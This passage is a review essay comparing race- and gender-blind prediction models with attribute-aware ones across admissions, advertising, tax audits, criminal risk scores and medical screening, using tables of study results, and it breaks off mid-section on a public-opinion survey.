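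Two people read every application at this university, and the ranking affects which ones they read first, so a place in the top pool does not guarantee admission. Based on conversations with the admissions office, the researchers assume that officers add good candidates to the class as they read, so the class may be full before they reach equally good files further down. That is plausible when a college accepts 5% of applicants, but the study could not measure how much reading order matters.

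### Most colleges have little preference to remove

The engineering university is also unusually selective. Sirolly, Ma and Kanoria (2025), in *The Impact of Race-Blind and Test-Optional Admissions on Racial Diversity and Merit*, examined a much wider range of colleges. They collected self-reported applications and results from more than 650,000 applicants to over 1,300 colleges, and based their main estimates on the years 2012 to 2020.

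Researchers sorted colleges into five tiers by average SAT score, estimated how much race affected admission in each, and simulated what would happen if colleges treated every applicant as White. In the top tier, which enrols 3% of students, the Black share of those admitted fell by 38% and the Hispanic share by 27%, while average SAT scores rose by about 10 points. The effects were smaller in the next two tiers. The researchers found no meaningful racial preferences in the bottom two, which enrol more than three-quarters of students.

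This simulation differs from blinding a model because Sirolly and colleagues switched off the effect of race and kept the weights on everything else, whereas Lee, Harvey and colleagues retrained their model, which let other inputs absorb some of the effect. Retraining should usually soften the loss, yet the fall at the engineering university was larger, perhaps because that university gave race more weight than the typical college in the top tier. Estimates vary widely between colleges. Sirolly and colleagues cite work on court records which predicted that ending racial preferences would cut the Black share of admitted students by 72% at Harvard and by 36% among in-state students at the University of North Carolina.

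The large dataset also has weaknesses. Applicants chose whether to report their results. The researchers had no data on family income or neighbourhood, so some of what looks like a preference based on race may be a preference for applicants from poorer backgrounds. The researchers also assumed that applicants would not change where they applied and that colleges would not change their other criteria.

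### Enrolment since the 2023 ruling

The US Supreme Court effectively ended race-conscious admissions in June 2023. Black students made up 18% of Harvard's entering class before the ruling and 14%, 11.5% and 9.3% of the three classes since, according to Muir (2026), in *Black Enrollment Falls for Third Straight Year, Asian Enrollment Rises*. The Asian American share of those three classes was 37%, 41% and 43.2%. The Hispanic share fell five points in 2025 and stayed at about 11% in 2026.

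The Associated Press collected figures from 20 other selective colleges and found that Black students' share of new students was also lower in autumn 2026 than in 2023 at almost all of them, according to Political Wire's *Black Enrollment Is Down at Selective Colleges* (2026). At Duke the share fell from 7% to 5% in one year (The Journal of Blacks in Higher Education's *Black First-Year Enrollment Is Down at Duke University* (2026)).

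The pattern varies between universities. In 2026 the Black share rose at Princeton and Columbia but fell at Harvard and Yale (Cane, 2026, *Black Freshman Enrollment Falls at Harvard and Yale*). Asian American students do not always gain when Black and Hispanic students lose. At Johns Hopkins all three groups' shares fell in 2026, though the Asian American share fell only slightly (Wolfe, 2026, *Black and Hispanic enrollment continues to fall at Johns Hopkins University*).

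These figures broadly support the simulations' prediction that URM students would lose places at very selective colleges, but they are a poor test of the predicted size of that loss. Enrolment depends on who applies, who is admitted and who accepts an offer, and 9% of Harvard's newest class did not report their race. Colleges have also changed other policies. Harvard, for example, brought back test requirements. Its Black share has fallen by nearly half, but over three years, whereas a model loses its information about race all at once.

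## When blinding changes little or narrows the gap

In the hiring and admissions studies, removing race reduced the number of Black and Hispanic applicants selected because the aware models had been raising their scores. Other aware models lower a group's scores, and blinding can then narrow the gap between groups. Höltgen and Oliver (2025) make a detailed case for this in *Reconsidering Fairness Through Unawareness From the Perspective of Model Multiplicity*. They argue that critics of blinding have been too quick to assume that a model with fewer inputs must be noticeably less accurate.

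### Equally accurate models can select different people

Model multiplicity means that many different models can be about equally accurate on the same task. It arises because some people's chance of success is close to 50%. Suppose a model accepts everyone with at least a 50% chance. Rejecting someone with a 51% chance lowers the probability of a correct decision only from 51% to 49%, so models can differ on many such decisions with very little difference in accuracy.

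Höltgen and Oliver calculate how far this can go. They start from the most accurate possible set of decisions and ask what share of people, d, a model could treat differently if its accuracy were lower by ε:

maximum d = M + (ε − E) ÷ 2λ

The model changes decisions in order, starting with the people whose true success rates are closest to 50%. Here λ is the distance from 50% at which the loss of accuracy reaches the permitted limit, M is the share of people less than λ from 50%, and E is the accuracy lost by changing the decisions about them.

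Suppose 5% of people have predicted probabilities one percentage point from 50%, another 10% are three points away, and everyone else is much further. The second model may be up to 0.4 points less accurate than the first. Changing the decision for the first 5% lowers accuracy by two points for each of them, or 0.1 points overall. The remaining 0.3 points allow changes for half of the next 10%, since each of those lowers accuracy by six points. The two models then disagree about 10% of people. If these people all belong to a group that makes up 48% of the population, and the second model accepts them all, that group's selection rate rises by 21 points.

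This is an upper limit for a model that can make any decision about anyone. A blind model usually can't reach it, because it has to treat people with identical permitted inputs alike. The result shows that a gap can be reduced a lot with little sacrifice, but not that removing the attribute will do so.

### How an aware model can widen a gap

Even a calibrated model can select two groups at rates that differ much more than their outcomes do. If everyone in one group has a 55% chance of success and everyone in the other has a 45% chance, their success rates differ by 10 points, but a 50% cut-off accepts all of the first group and none of the second. Höltgen and Oliver prove that the selection gap is at least as large as the outcome gap whenever the better-off group is more common at every score above the cut-off and the other group is more common at every score below it.

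Logistic regression can make this worse. It adds or subtracts a fixed amount for group membership before converting the total into a probability, and that amount changes the probability more in the middle of the scale than near the ends. In one of Höltgen and Oliver's examples, a group difference that moves a prediction from 90% to 95% also moves one from 50% to 68%. A penalty that seems modest for strong candidates can therefore exclude many people near a 50% cut-off.

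They illustrate this with census data from New York, using only education and sex to predict whether someone earned at least $50,000.

| Model | Education needed by men | Education needed by women | Men selected | Women selected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aware | Associate's degree | Master's degree | 47.7% | 21.2% | 70.0% |
| Blind | Bachelor's degree | Bachelor's degree | 38.9% | 44.9% | 69.9% |

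Blinding barely reduced accuracy, and it changed the gap in selection rates from 26.5 points in men's favor to six points in women's favor. The women in the data had more education, so a model that used only education selected more of them, even though men more often had high incomes. The blind model is the better choice for someone who wants equal selection rates, but may not be for someone who wants accurate predictions for each sex.

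In a fuller model of incomes across the United States, the weight on being female was −0.86. Setting it to zero and leaving the other weights alone would also select the women to whom the aware model gave probabilities between about 30% and 50%. These women made up 6.9% of the sample, and all women made up 48%, so women's selection rate would rise by about 14 points. Höltgen and Oliver say accuracy would change by at most 0.7 points, but their printed formula gives a much higher limit. If the aware model's predictions for women are calibrated, accuracy would fall by at most about 2.8 points.

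Their tests on real data are more persuasive than this calculation. They trained aware and blind models on US census records of income and employment, covering up to 3.2 million people, and on records of 69,372 Swiss jobseekers. They used both logistic regression and gradient-boosted trees, and removed one attribute at a time. Blinding reduced the gap in selection rates by 15% to 80%, while accuracy never fell by more than 1% and sometimes rose. Removing sex produced the largest reductions, while removing race from the census models reduced the gap by around 20%.

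These tests use a 50% cut-off. When a model instead fills a fixed number of places, only the order of scores matters, so a fixed penalty no longer has an extra effect in the middle of the probability scale. The penalty still moves members of the group down the ranking, and swapping people with similar scores still reduces accuracy only slightly.

### Rebuilding Austria's jobseeker model

Austria's public employment service, the AMS, planned to use a model to decide which unemployed people could get expensive job training. The model sorted people by their chances of finding work, and the AMS would offer training only to the middle group, which it expected to benefit most. The model subtracted points for being a woman and more points for caring responsibilities, which it counted only for women. It put 5% of women and 3% of men in the group with the worst prospects. Officials defended the model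 as reflecting people's real chances in the labour market. After legal and political disputes, the AMS had still not put it into use when Höltgen and Oliver wrote in 2025.

The study didn't have the Austrian data, so it rebuilt the model as closely as possible with the Swiss records. The model predicts whether someone will be employed for at least six of the next 24 months and puts anyone with less than a 25% chance in the lowest group. The last column of the table gives the probability that a model ranks a person who found work above one who didn't.

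| Model | Men in lowest group | Women in lowest group | Gap | Correctly ranked pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, aware | 1.6% | 2.2% | 0.7 points | 68.0% |
| Logistic regression, blind | 1.7% | 2.0% | 0.2 points | 68.0% |
| Boosted trees, aware | 3.9% | 8.3% | 4.4 points | 70.0% |
| Boosted trees, blind | 4.5% | 6.1% | 1.6 points | 69.7% |

With boosted trees, blinding cut the gap by almost two-thirds and made the ranking only slightly worse. The share of men placed in the lowest group rose from 3.9% to 4.5%, but the group as a whole shrank from about 5.8% to 5.2% of all jobseekers, so women gained more than men lost. If the number of training places had been fixed, men would have lost as many places as women gained.

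This is good evidence that gender was not necessary for accuracy. It doesn't show that the blind model would have given training to the people who would benefit most, because neither version predicts the effect of training. Höltgen and Oliver recommend testing both versions where possible, rather than blinding by default.

### Facebook audiences: the other inputs carried the information

Facebook's advertising tools were an early test of blinding on a very large commercial system. A tool called Lookalike Audiences let advertisers upload a list of people and find other users who resembled them. In 2019, to settle a lawsuit over housing discrimination, the company agreed to change the tool for housing, credit and job advertisements. The new version, Special Ad Audiences, could not use age, gender, relationship status, religious views, school, political views, zip code or whom a user was interested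 in. It could still use people's online behaviour.

Sapiezynski, Ghosh and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"*, compared the two tools by giving each the same lists of 10,000 voters whose gender, age or race they knew from public records. For gender and age, they also ran the same plain advertisement for Google's search engine to the audiences from both tools.

With an all-female list, the audience that saw the ad was 96.1% female under the old tool and 91.2% female under the blind one. With an all-male list, the audience was over 99% male under the old tool and over 95% male under the blind one. Age followed a similar pattern. Lists of people aged 18 to 24 produced audiences with an average age of about 22 under both tools.

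Facebook did not report the race of the people who saw an advertisement, so the researchers used its estimates of audience size. They excluded a list of 900,000 Black or White voters in North Carolina and used the drop in the estimate to approximate how many of those voters were in the audience.

| Voters on the original list | Tool | Share of Black voters included | Share of White voters included |
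|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Lookalike | 61.0% | 16.0% |
| Black | Special Ad | 62.3% | 12.3% |
| White | Lookalike | 16.9% | 42.0% |
| White | Special Ad | 10.4% | 35.8% |

The new tool did not reduce the racial gap in this comparison. When the researchers repeated the test with 20 new lists for each race, the gap was slightly smaller under the new tool but still clear. Race was not among the fields the settlement removed, so this part of the study tests the effect of removing possible proxies for race, such as zip code and school. Most people in the audiences were not on the voter lists, so their race is unknown.

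The researchers also imitated an employer looking for people similar to its staff. When they gave the blind tool a list of Facebook employees, 88% of the people who saw a job advertisement were men, compared with 54% when they gave it a list of random Americans. An employer who chose the blind tool to avoid discrimination would have recruited mainly from the group it already employed.

Proxies made this possible, and the tool used them because its task was to find people who resembled a list. When everyone on the list is a woman, behaviour typical of women is useful for that task. Skew can also arise after the audience is chosen. When the researchers ran two job advertisements with the same roughly balanced audience, Facebook delivered the one for supermarket jobs mostly to women (72%) and the one for jobs in artificial intelligence mostly to men (66%).

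Meta, Facebook's parent company, stopped using Special Ad Audiences for housing advertisements under a June 2022 settlement, according to the Justice Department. It built a new system to reduce racial and other disparities in who sees those advertisements. Meta and the Justice Department later agreed on compliance targets for the system, with court oversight until June 2026. Unlike Special Ad Audiences, this remedy addressed who saw an advertisement as well as the information used to choose that audience.

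### Dropout models: the attributes had little to add

Blinding can also change very little because the attribute was barely useful to the model. *Should College Dropout Prediction Models Include Protected Attributes?* (Yu, Lee and Kizilcec, 2021) examines models that identify students who may need support. The models used students' backgrounds and first-term results to predict who would not return a year after starting. The data covered 93,457 on-campus students and 24,198 online students who enrolled at a large US public university between 2012 and 2018.

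The aware models included four attributes that the blind models left out: gender, whether a student was from an underrepresented minority, whether they were in the first generation of their family to attend college, and whether they had high financial need. The researchers trained both on earlier students and tested them on those who started in autumn 2018. The table shows the results for gradient-boosted trees.

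| | Aware | Blind |
|---|---|---|
| Campus students: correct predictions | 83.9% | 83.9% |
| Campus students: dropouts identified | 54.1% | 54.1% |
| Online students: correct predictions | 75.8% | 75.6% |
| Online students: dropouts identified | 67.3% | 67.1% |

None of these differences was statistically significant. The gaps in accuracy between groups also stayed about the same, so blinding did not make the predictions noticeably more or less fair.

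Yu and colleagues tested two explanations. They first tried to predict dropout from the four attributes alone, including every combination of them. The attributes explained almost nothing, with a McFadden's R² of 0.006, where zero means no improvement over predicting the average. They then tried to predict each attribute from the inputs in the blind model. Only gender was somewhat predictable, with scores of 0.159 for online students and 0.187 for those on campus.

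The effect was therefore small mainly because the attributes added little, which is quite different from what happened at Facebook. A college with other inputs might get a different result. *Fairness Theatre* (2026), a study of systems that warn colleges about struggling students, lists postal code, first language and funding source as inputs that can carry demographic information. The inputs that Yu and colleagues describe include neither postal code nor first language.

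Adding the attributes changed the order of students only slightly. Among the 6,939 online students in the test, those with high financial need moved down the risk ranking by an average of 60 places, and other students moved up by about 105. Yu and colleagues regard this as slightly fairer because it narrowed the difference in predicted risk between a group with a higher dropout rate and one with a lower rate. But if the college offers support to the students at the top of the list, the blind model would be better for students with high need, because some of them could lose that support when the attributes are added.

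The study is limited by how hard dropout was to predict. For on-campus students, predicting that everyone would return would have been right 83.1% of the time, barely less often than the real models. The four attributes did little to improve a rather weak model, but they might matter more at a college where dropout rates differ more between groups.

### Recent comparisons in lending and medicine

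Studies from 2025 and 2026 also found that the effect of removing protected attributes varies with the setting. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) compares five types of mortgage-lending model with and without race. Including race made random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees, very slightly fairer, and it made almost no difference to another type. A lender that tested only one type could therefore draw the wrong conclusion about the others.

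*Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025), an audit of a financial technology company, estimates that if the company's blind model used race and gender, approval rates would fall by three percentage points for Black borrowers and half a point for men. They would rise by 1.5 points for women and one point for other racial and ethnic groups. On approvals alone, blinding therefore helps some legally protected groups, such as Black borrowers, and hurts others, such as women. The blind model also estimated risk less accurately for some groups, which affects the interest rates they pay.

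The clearest recent evidence for leaving out race comes from medicine. In *Investigating Trustworthiness of Nonparametric Deep Survival Models for Alzheimer's Disease Progression Analysis* (2026), removing race made nearly all the models more accurate and fairer. An extra input can worsen predictions for new patients if a model learns chance patterns from it, especially when some groups are small. The models predicted disease progression and did not select people for limited places, so the result is stronger evidence about accuracy than about who would be selected.

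### A racial gap in tax audits without race in the model

A model can select groups at very unequal rates without ever being given the protected attribute. In the US, for example, Black taxpayers face about three to five times the tax audit rate of others.

Elzayn and colleagues had to measure this gap without knowing anyone's race. They had data on 148 million tax returns for 2014, including about 780,000 audits. For each return, they estimated the probability that the taxpayer was Black from their first name, surname and census block group, an area that typically has 600 to 3,000 residents.

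The estimate starts from the Black share of the population, about 12%, and adjusts it for the taxpayer's first name, surname and neighbourhood. Suppose Black people are three times as likely as others to have that first name, twice as likely to have that surname and four times as likely to live in that neighbourhood. Multiplying the starting odds of 12 to 88 by 3 × 2 × 4 gives odds of about 3.3 to 1, or a probability of 77%. The calculation assumes that names and neighbourhood are unrelated among people of the same race, which is probably not quite true, but the researchers got similar results using only the neighbourhood.

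They then estimated the audit gap in two ways. The first method counted the taxpayer above as 0.77 of a Black taxpayer and 0.23 of a non-Black one when calculating each group's audit rate, and gave a gap of 0.81 percentage points. The second fitted a straight line relating the probability of being Black to the chance of an audit, and gave a gap of 1.34 points.

Elzayn and colleagues proved that the true gap lies between these figures if two conditions hold. The first is that, among taxpayers with the same estimated probability of being Black, those who are Black face more audits on average. The second is that, among taxpayers of the same race, those with a higher estimated probability also face more audits on average. They checked both conditions by matching about 2.5 million taxpayers to North Carolina voter records, which include self-reported race. Both held, and records from six other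 states gave similar results.

The gap was concentrated among people who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a benefit for low-income workers. The IRS audited Black claimants more often than other claimants who had underpaid by similar amounts, so differences in unpaid tax could not explain the gap.

The researchers used the random audits to simulate other ways of choosing returns. They trained one model to predict how much a taxpayer had overclaimed in refundable credits, which can be paid even to someone who owes no tax, and another to predict all underpaid tax, including tax on unreported income. They also simulated perfect versions that used the true amounts. Every method audited the same share of EITC claimants, about 1.45%.

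| How returns are chosen | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited |
|---|---|---|
| Actual IRS selection | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Predicted credit overclaims | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| True credit overclaims | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Predicted total underpaid tax | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| True total underpaid tax | 0.74% | 1.63% |

Changing what the model predicts reversed the gap. The IRS keeps its exact method confidential, but the simulation that predicts credit overclaims produces audit rates close to the actual ones, and official documents describe overclaims as the main target of the IRS's EITC programme.

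The target matters because the groups tend to make different mistakes. An estimated 27% of Black claimants had wrongly claimed a child or other dependant, compared with 16% of other claimants. The rules are complicated. For instance, someone cannot claim an unmarried partner's child even if they help to support that child. The people who owed the most tax had usually hidden business income, and relatively few of them were Black.

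Prediction errors widened the gap, from 1.08 points when the simulation used true credit overclaims to 1.75 points when it used predicted ones. The researchers suggest that missing data contributed. Birth records for children claimed by Black taxpayers more often lacked the father's details, which makes valid claims harder to confirm. Better data might therefore reduce the gap, but even with a perfect model of credit overclaims, Black claimants would be audited almost twice as often as others.

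Auditing for total underpaid tax would cost more because the IRS would audit more returns with substantial business income. Auditing an EITC return of that kind cost the IRS about $370, compared with $23 for other EITC returns. But the returns chosen by the model of total underpaid tax averaged $10,164 in underpaid tax, while those chosen by the model of credit overclaims averaged $5,952. The extra tax found would far exceed the extra cost, though the IRS might have to conduct fewer audits until it had more trained staff.

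The IRS has since changed how it selects EITC returns for audit. *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025), a report from the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), describes a new scoring model, fewer EITC audits and two trials of machine learning. One trial covers business expenses, partly to test the researchers' proposal. TIGTA found that the IRS had not yet set measurable goals for reducing the racial gap.

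FedScoop reported that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, had found that the old system's risk scores for the EITC programme varied by sex and had not changed since 2001.

### What separates these cases

An organisation that has data on a protected attribute can estimate the effect of blinding before it blinds its model. One way is to predict the attribute from the other inputs, as Yu and colleagues did. The better the prediction, the less blinding will change, as the omitted-variable formula implies. Even if the prediction is poor, blinding may change little if the aware model gave the attribute a small weight.

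Whether blinding helps or hurts a group depends partly on past outcomes. If employers discriminated against women, a model trained on who found work will score women lower, and blinding will usually undo part of that penalty. If a college gave extra consideration to Black applicants, as in the admissions study, blinding reduces the number of them admitted. The effect also depends on whether the model adds an exploration bonus, which can favour a group with a low predicted success rate.

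The prediction target should be examined first, because a comparison between a blind and an aware model normally uses the same target for both and so can't reveal a gap that the target creates. The IRS could have added race to its model of credit overclaims, found that audit rates hardly changed, and concluded that its selection method was sound, even though a different target would have reversed the racial gap in audit rates.

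## When blinding makes scores less accurate for one group

A blind model can be right on average but wrong for each group. Suppose that, among people with identical files, members of group A have a 20% risk of some outcome and members of group B have a 10% risk. If there are equal numbers of each, a blind model gives them all 15%, which is too low for group A and too high for group B.

The harm depends on the cut-off. With a cut-off of 12%, the blind model selects all these people, including the members of B, whose true risk is below 12%. With a cut-off of 17%, it selects none of them and misses every member of A. With a cut-off of 5% or 25%, it makes the same decisions as an aware model.

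Groups are rarely equal in size. Let p be the share of people with a given file who belong to A, and let a and b be the two groups' risks. Then:

blind score = pa + (1 − p)b

The score is too low for A by (1 − p)(a − b) and too high for B by p(a − b). If A makes up only 10% of these people, the blind score is 11%, which is nine points too low for A and one point too high for B. The error is larger for the smaller group because the blind score is an average that mostly reflects the larger group. The errors cancel out across both groups, so an organisation that checks only whether its scores are accurate on average will miss the problem. To find it, the organisation needs data on the protected attribute, even if its model never uses that data.

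The effect of blinding on accuracy depends on how much risk differs between groups among people with the same file. If the permitted inputs already account for the difference between groups, a equals b and blinding does not reduce accuracy. This was nearly true of the college dropout models.

### Women's scores in criminal justice

Many US courts and probation services use scores that predict whether someone will reoffend. In many places women reoffend less often than men with similar records, so a score that ignores gender overstates women's risk. Corbett-Davies and Goel illustrate this with data from Broward County, Florida, on COMPAS, a proprietary risk tool. Fewer than half of the women with a score of seven reoffended, compared with more than 60% of the men. Women with a seven reoffended about as often as men with a five, and this two-point difference held across the scale.

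A judge who detained everyone who scored seven or above would therefore detain some women who were less risky than men the judge released. A court that took gender into account could detain fewer people, particularly women, with the same benefit to public safety.

Skeem, Monahan and Lowenkamp found a similar pattern in a 2016 study of 14,310 federal offenders, which Palo Alto University's *Gender Equality is an Inequality in Risk Assessment* summarises. They examined a tool that leaves out gender and helps probation officers decide who needs intensive services. Among people the tool rated "moderate" risk, women had a 37% chance of rearrest and men a 52% chance. At a given score, men were 1.53 times as likely as women to be arrested for any crime and 2.27 times as likely for a violent one. Women scored slightly lower on average because they had shorter criminal records, but the records captured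 only part of the difference in risk.

The same tool gave a different result for race. In a study of more than 34,000 offenders, a given score meant roughly the same chance of rearrest for Black and White people. But a score that predicts arrests accurately can still predict crime inaccurately. If police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, this distorts both their prior arrest records and the rearrests that researchers use to check the score. Differences in policing could also explain part of the gender gap, but are less likely to explain all of it, because the gap is widest for violent crime, where researchers consider arrest data more reliable.

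Giving women more weight in the training data doesn't solve the problem. In *Comparing meters to yards*, Hamilton, Kobie and Kigerl tested several ways of building a risk tool with data on 241,596 young people in ten states. Gender-neutral tools tended to put girls in too high a risk category. Tools that oversampled girls or weighted the sexes equally had similar problems, while gender-specific tools did not. As the formula above shows, reweighting changes p, which moves the blind score closer to the girls' true risk, but a girl and a boy with the same file still get the same score.

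### Both errors at one cut-off

In medicine, a high score usually leads to a test or closer follow-up, so patients can miss this care when a model underestimates their risk. For type 2 diabetes, a blood test is generally worthwhile for people whose risk is above about 1.5%. In *Designing Equitable Algorithms*, Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023) estimated diabetes risk for about 18,000 adults in a US health survey. Their blind model used only age and body mass index (BMI), a measure of weight relative to height. It underestimated risk for Asian, Black and Hispanic patients and overestimated it for White patients.

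| Hypothetical patient | Blind estimate | Actual risk for similar patients of the same race | Blind recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian, aged 30, BMI 21.5 | 1.15% | About 2% | No test |
| White, aged 40, BMI 20.5 | 1.9% | 1.3% | Test |

The blind model failed to recommend a test for nearly 14% of Asian patients who could expect to benefit from one, and recommended a test for about 9% of White patients who would be better off without it.

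In *Reevaluating the Role of Race and Ethnicity in Diabetes Screening*, Coots, Saghafian and colleagues (2023) used the same survey and added patient information such as waist size, family history, income and health insurance. The blind estimates were still too high for some groups and too low for others.

### How much is the extra accuracy worth?

Coots and colleagues nevertheless found that patients would gain surprisingly little if the model used race. They valued the cost of a test, including time off work, at $100, and the benefit of detecting a case of diabetes at 70 times as much, or $7,000, so a test is worthwhile if the risk is above 1 in 70, or about 1.4%. The Asian patient in the table has an expected loss of $40 from missing the test (0.02 × $7,000 − $100), and the White patient has an expected loss of $9 from an unnecessary test.

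Most patients would lose nothing if race were removed, because their risk is far enough from the cut-off that both models give the same recommendation. The recommendations matched for 84% of Asian patients and 97% of Black patients. The average gain from using race was about $1.50 per person overall, almost $8 for Asian patients, and about five cents for Black and Hispanic patients. Coots and colleagues suggest that gains this small may not justify using race if it would, for example, reduce patients' trust in medicine.

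This reasoning holds only if there are enough tests for everyone who would benefit. The cut-off is then the point where a test is barely worth having, so a mistake there does little harm. If the budget covered only half of all adults, the cut-off would rise to about 6%, and a patient at that risk would gain 0.06 × $7,000 − $100, or $320, from a test. Using race would then help minority patients roughly ten times as much as when there are enough tests. Some of that gain would come at the expense of White patients, because the number of tests would be fixed.

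Interviews and college places are usually rationed in this way, so the small gains in diabetes screening are weak evidence about either. In *A Framework for Considering the Value of Race and Ethnicity*, a later paper on heart disease, breast cancer and lung cancer, Coots, Saghafian and colleagues (2025) also conclude that race-aware models may be more useful for rationing.

### Which women a breast cancer model flags

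Kerlikowske, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of race and ethnicity on advanced breast cancer risk prediction model*, examined a model that helps doctors decide how often to screen women and whether to offer extra imaging. They refitted it without race, using records of 931,186 women. Among women who had annual mammograms, the blind model predicted 61% as many advanced cancers as occurred in Black women and 28% more than occurred in Asian women.

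The original model's predictions matched the number of cancers in every group. This is unsurprising, because a logistic regression with an input for each group will match the group totals in its own training data almost automatically.

The tool labels women "intermediate" or "high" risk if they are in roughly the top quarter of predicted risk, so these labels are limited in number, much like interviews. The table covers women screened every year.

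| Labelled intermediate or high risk | Aware | Blind |
|---|---|---|
| All Black women | 58.5% | 24.1% |
| All White women | 14.5% | 18.9% |
| All Asian women | 3.4% | 10.2% |
| Black women with advanced cancer | 75.3% | 47.5% |
| Asian women with advanced cancer | 6.1% | 16.7% |

Blinding the model made it miss many more cancers in Black women, whose rate of advanced breast cancer is about twice that of White women. But the aware model labelled most Black women at raised risk, including many who would not develop advanced cancer and might have unnecessary scans or biopsies.

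The aware model may not have identified many more cancers in total. The chance that it ranked a woman with advanced cancer above one without was 68.2%, compared with 67.7% for the blind model. White women had about two-thirds of the advanced cancers in the annual group, and the blind model flagged more of these than the aware model did. Including race seems to have changed which women's cancers were flagged more than it changed the total. Kerlikowske and colleagues favour keeping race in the model because doing so identifies more of the group at greatest risk.

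### When a medical record means less for one group

Blinding can also cause errors when a piece of information is less reliable for one group. Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024), in *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, studied colorectal cancer among 77,836 adults, mostly in the south-eastern United States. Black participants were less likely than White participants to report a relative with the disease and more likely to say they didn't know whether they had one, even though they developed the disease slightly more often.

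A reported family history raised the odds of developing colorectal cancer within ten years by 74% for White participants but made no difference for Black participants. One likely reason is that a Black patient's file may show no family history because a doctor never asked or the patient did not know.

In the blind model, a family history of cancer raised everyone's predicted odds of the disease by 26%. In the aware model, it raised them by 80% for White participants and 2% for Black participants. The aware model also gave Black participants without a known family history 38% higher odds than similar White participants. When each model flagged the half of participants with the highest predicted risk, Black participants made up 74.4% of those flagged by the aware model and 66.1% of those flagged by the blind one. They were 69.1% of the sample, so the blind model flagged them at a lower rate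 than White participants despite their higher cancer rate.

Poor records of family history probably explain only a small part of this shift. Even if a tenth of Black participants had a family history that the survey missed and that raised their odds by 74%, the group's average odds would rise by only about 7%. Zink and colleagues also mention differences in screening, access to care and environment. Better family records alone probably would not make the blind model accurate for both groups.

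### Mixed results for cancer recurrence

Including race does not always improve a medical model. In *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence*, Khor, Haupt and colleagues (2023) studied 4,230 patients who had surgery in Southern California. Within three years, the cancer returned in 9.5% of White patients, 13.8% of Black patients, 13.0% of Hispanic patients and 12.5% of Asian and Pacific Islander patients. They flagged anyone with a predicted risk of at least 5% for closer follow-up, choosing a low cut-off because missing a recurrence is much worse than doing an unnecessary test.

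| | Recurrences missed, blind | Recurrences missed, aware | False alarms, blind | False alarms, aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 3.1% | 7.9% | 69.1% | 64.1% |
| Black | 8.3% | 7.0% | 65.0% | 74.9% |
| Hispanic | 12.0% | 9.2% | 70.0% | 75.7% |
| Asian and Pacific Islander | 10.0% | 1.6% | 64.4% | 81.9% |
| All patients | 7.2% | 7.3% | 68.2% | 69.9% |

False alarm rates are percentages of the patients whose cancer did not return. The aware model missed fewer recurrences among minority patients and more among White patients, while the total hardly changed. Some of these differences involve very few people. Only about 76 Black patients had a recurrence, so the fall from 8.3% to 7.0% is a difference of about one person.

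Khor and colleagues conclude that leaving out race can make predictions less accurate for minority patients. Their calibration results support this. For Black patients, the blind model's estimates were too high at the low end of the risk scale and too low at the high end, and including race largely corrected this. But the blind model had a slightly better "net benefit", which weighs recurrences found against unnecessary follow-up, for Black and White patients, while the aware model had a slightly better one for the other two groups.

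They also tried two more elaborate models that let the weight on every input differ by race. Both were worse overall, probably because the smaller groups had too little data to estimate so many separate weights.

### The case for blindness as a principle

Some people object to using race or gender even when it makes predictions more accurate. They think a person should be judged as an individual, not by what other people of the same race or gender have done. A court that uses race in its risk scores partly bases its decision about whether to release a Black defendant on the past behaviour of other Black defendants.

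The usual reply is that a blind score also relies on the behaviour of other people. The blind model's estimate of 1.9% for the White patient above is an average over people of the same age and BMI, and the aware model's 1.3% is an average over people who also share the patient's race. Neither estimate uses any other facts about the patient, so someone who rejects group averages altogether would have to reject both models.

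I think this reply rebuts the claim that blind models treat people as individuals, but there are other reasons to treat race differently from BMI. Race has been a basis for oppression, and racial categories are crude. In Undark's *Medicine’s Move Toward Race-Neutral Risk Assessments* (2026), a doctor who supports new race-neutral guidelines for heart disease describes having to guess or ask whether a patient was "Black, White, or other". Crude categories also limit accuracy. Kerlikowske and colleagues could not separate Pacific Islander women, who have a higher risk of advanced breast cancer, from other women in a mixed category. But a blind model would not help these women, because it averages them with an even broader group.

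Using race in medicine may also encourage people to see racial differences in health as biological, when they often result from unequal living conditions and access to care. It can harm patients directly too. Several hospitals stopped adjusting estimates of kidney function for race, partly out of concern that the adjustment could give Black patients lower priority for transplants.

Manski's *Patient-Centered Appraisal of Race-Free Clinical Risk Assessment* (2021) responds that a predictor can be useful without being a known cause. Doctors use a family history of breast cancer to estimate a woman's risk without knowing how much of it comes from genes or a shared environment. This is a good answer to the claim that using race requires a causal link, but it doesn't stop patients or doctors from drawing the wrong conclusion. Manski also acknowledges that some patients fear their data will be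 misused because of the history of race in American medicine. Evidence that the data will help them might persuade some of these patients, but not those who object to any use of race.

The harm from blinding also depends on whether people are competing for limited places. In a later version of their review, written with three co-authors, Corbett-Davies and Goel contrast diabetes tests, which everyone could have, with college admissions. A blind rule for testing can leave some patients in every group worse off without helping anyone else, whereas people may reasonably disagree about who should lose out when college places are limited.

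### Do people support blindness for its own sake?

In a 2021 paper, Nyarko and colleagues tested whether people prefer blind algorithms on principle or because they expect better results for disadvantaged groups. The participants were a representative sample of 1,009 US adults, 209 computer scientists and 249 practising lawyers. The researchers randomly assigned them to consider either race or gender in pretrial risk tools, and asked them to choose between a blind tool and one that used the attribute.

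Among members of the public who got no further information, 90% preferred the race-blind tool (76% strongly preferred it), and 65% preferred the gender-blind tool. On a scale from −3 (strongly prefer the blind tool) to 3 (strongly prefer the aware one), the answers on race imply an average of about −2.2.

Other participants first read a short argument that blinding could hurt Black or female defendants. The argument about race was that the police often arrest Black men for minor offences but let White men go, so three previous arrests may be weaker evidence of how dangerous a Black man is. The argument about gender was that women are less likely to commit violent crimes.

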